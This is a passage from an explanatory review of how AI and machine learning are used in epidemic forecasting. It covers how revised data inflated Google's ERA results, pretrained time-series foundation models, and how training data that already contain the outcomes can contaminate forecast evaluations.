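ERA's programs only matched the ensemble where the data were hardly revised. If they had been better at forecasting, they should have beaten it there too. The nine combinations of state and week with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of ERA's total advantage. Bracher and Funk conclude that revised data explain virtually all of the reported 11% gain. ERA's versions of the hub models used the same revised data, so their scores are probably too good as well.

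Google then entered a new version in the US hubs during the 2025–26 season, submitting forecasts before the outcomes were known. CDC (2026) includes it among the flu forecasts for February. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version consistently matched or beat the hub ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV. According to Bracher and Funk, it ranked first for all three diseases.

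This is strong evidence that AI can write competitive forecasting programs. The new version combined many programs instead of choosing one, so some of its success may come from averaging, which also improves forecasts by human teams.

ERA's results also depend on the language model that writes the code. In a flu forecasting task, its best program had a WIS of 93 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used for the main results, and 73 with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores come from the data used to choose the programs, so they probably overstate how well the programs would forecast new data.

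### Models pretrained on other series

A pretrained time-series model learns general patterns from a large collection of series, which may include data on electricity use or sales. It can then forecast a new series without further training, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. *Zero-shot forecasting of epidemics* notes that conventional methods must learn from past data on the same task, which are often scarce in an epidemic. A pretrained model might therefore be most useful in the first weeks of an outbreak.

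In *Foundation models for time series forecasting and policy evaluation*, Kalahasti, Faucher and colleagues tested five foundation models on diseases including influenza, RSV, chickenpox and dengue, and found that their short-term forecasts were accurate. In *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026) compared models on flu-like illness in US regions. Neither study covers COVID-19 deaths.

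Many early pretrained models accept only one series at a time, so they cannot use cases to forecast deaths. Newer ones accept several. But while a model can learn about trends and weekly cycles from electricity or sales data, it cannot learn from that data how many patients will die of a new disease. *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics* (2026) proposes building pretrained models for epidemics and calls for investment in open datasets.

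*Large language models as versatile predictive engines for notifiable infectious diseases*, one of the few recent studies to forecast deaths, fine-tuned a small language model on monthly counts of many diseases. Monthly data are too coarse to show a lag of two or three weeks, so the study provides little evidence about how much case counts help to forecast deaths. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, finds no clear evidence that language models extrapolate numbers more accurately than specialised models. It suggests that their strengths are finding information and using other tools.

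### When the training data contain the answers

A pretrained model can have a bigger unfair advantage than ERA had, because its training data may include the outcomes it is supposed to forecast. COVID-19 counts are public and widely copied. Suppose a researcher gives a model the Massachusetts data up to 3 January 2022 and asks for the next four weeks. If the training data included the later counts, the model might forecast the 8 January peak in cases, which no forecaster could have known about at the time. Removing Massachusetts from the training data might not be enough, since other states had similar waves. A language model could also have learned about the peak from news articles.

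Aygün and colleagues report that GIFT-Eval, a general forecasting benchmark with 28 datasets, changed its definition of "zero-shot" in August 2025 because so many pretrained models had been trained on test data.

Testing on later weeks than those used for fine-tuning does not solve the problem. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) warn in *SpatialEpiBench* that simple splits by date do not reflect real-time forecasting. Lu and colleagues used a stricter test, revealing each week's outcomes only after all of that week's forecasts were final. But Meta released LLaMA 2, the basis of the original PandemicLLM, in July 2023, after their test period had ended, so its training text may have described some of the waves in the test. PandemicLLM's poor results for BA.5 suggest that any such knowledge did not help much.

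Researchers can reduce the risk by using only models whose training data end before the test period and giving them only the counts available at the time. This is difficult when developers don't publish their training data. Prospective tests avoid the problem entirely because teams submit forecasts before the outcomes exist, and Bracher and Funk recommend them for this reason. But a prospective test takes a whole season to produce a few dozen weekly forecasts, and Bracher and Funk point out that a model's relative performance can change markedly over time. The US hub's current tests also don't cover deaths, so they can't show whether machine learning improves forecasts of deaths.
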